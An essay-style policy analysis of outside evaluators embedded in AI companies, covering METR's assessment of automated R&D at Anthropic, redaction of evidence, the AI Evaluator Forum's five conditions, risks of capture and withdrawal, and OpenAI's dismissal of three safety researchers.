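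This was only a partial test of embedded assessment, because METR had restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, and Anthropic did not announce employee-like access until 15 October, two weeks before the work ended. Still, METR learned things that outsiders could not have. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

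The public statement sounded much more certain than the private one, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they must trust METR's judgement about what it means.

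### Amodei's proposal and the evaluators' conditions

Support for permanently embedding evaluators in AI companies grew quickly in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm that any slowdown was real, as Krywko reported. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such a team whatever its rivals did, and to giving it desks, company laptops, ongoing access and the right to publish. Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

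Six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter setting out five minimum conditions. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements that autumn.

| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's arrangements |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent: they keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens |
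| Several organisations with different expertise take part and can say where they disagree | METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are evaluators |
| Evaluators are open about methods, findings, access and terms, can speak directly to the board, and face only brief, narrow redactions | METR described its access and the redactions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
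| Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators' funding survives an unflattering report | METR has no fee to lose, but relies on Anthropic for access and tokens |
| Evaluators have access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations | Limited for most of the autumn assessment, with employee-like access from October |

Anthropic meets the second condition best, at least on paper. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, which fits the first condition. But if a large consulting firm like Accenture also wants to sell its services to AI companies, it will find the first condition harder to meet than a small nonprofit will.

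The letter's signatories include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if embedding became standard. That is a reason to read the letter with some care, although its conditions would also restrict how those organisations earn money. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers, most of whom will never be embedded at Anthropic.

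### Capture, redaction and consent

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its point of view. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

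METR's November reports are some evidence against capture, at least over eleven weeks. METR published the view that Anthropic may have passed its own warning threshold, and it drew attention to the redactions. But capture would probably take longer than eleven weeks, and the clearest sign of it would be evaluators leaving criticisms out of their reports.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making evaluators wait before taking a job with the developer. Senior American bank examiners, for example, may have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Rotation is the most direct remedy, but it requires many evaluators, who are scarce. If METR replaced its team of six every three months, 24 people would pass through Anthropic in a year, almost as many as METR's 25 technical staff. Each new group would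 also have to learn Anthropic's systems from scratch. Review by colleagues outside the company takes much less staff time and could start now.

Redaction drew equally strong objections. Amodei would let Anthropic remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

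Chiodo goes too far, since a report that explained how to get around a company's monitoring would help attackers. The terms of METR's autumn assessment were a bigger problem than those Amodei had proposed in September, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than he had described. Anthropic apparently did not use that right to hide everything awkward, since the gap between its public and private estimates came out.

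Narrower rules might not have changed much in this case. Details of how a company speeds up its research are intellectual property, which the Forum's letter allows companies to protect. Publishing them could also help rivals do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was investigating. But evidence that only METR has seen can't help other researchers develop better methods, which is Cotra's main concern. One solution would be to let a second evaluation organisation read the redacted material under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agreed with METR, so that readers had a check on METR's judgement without competitors getting the data.

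Consent is the hardest of the three problems to fix. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement or let it lapse, whereas a nuclear plant cannot send its resident inspectors away. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. The public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. They think the clause could persuade more companies to take part, but could also hide the worst results.

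Letting companies withdraw silently would be worse. Suppose five companies join an exercise like the Frontier Risk Report and one leaves after seeing its private results. If nobody may mention the fifth company, readers see four fairly reassuring assessments and have no reason to suspect that the worst is missing. Disclosing even just that a company had withdrawn would be useful, because people could ask why.

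Companies have some legitimate reasons to want to be able to withdraw from these arrangements. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. While participation is voluntary, a company that invites evaluators takes on a risk that competitors can avoid by refusing them. Legally requiring all companies to accept evaluators would remove that disadvantage. The yearly audits that Illinois will require are a partial step, but they don't place anyone inside a company permanently.

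Until such a duty exists, the main protection is publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised evaluators employee-like access, so either would have to explain itself if it sent them away. This safeguard is weak, but it protects a well-known team with a published schedule of reports better than a one-off test that few people knew about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators can't see. They have more reason to do so if they think they could lose their jobs for talking.

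On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

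Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still break a rule about which documents to send or which channel to use. Outsiders have not seen the messages and policies needed to judge whether that happened and whether dismissal was proportionate. Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who is unsure what the rules allow now has a strong reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

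The Forum's conditions would only partly solve this problem. They include candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but they protect only the evaluators from retaliation, not the employees who speak to them. A company could state in writing what employees may share with embedded evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone who follows that rule in good faith. The rule would also help the company more easily distinguish a leak from an honest answer to an evaluator's question.
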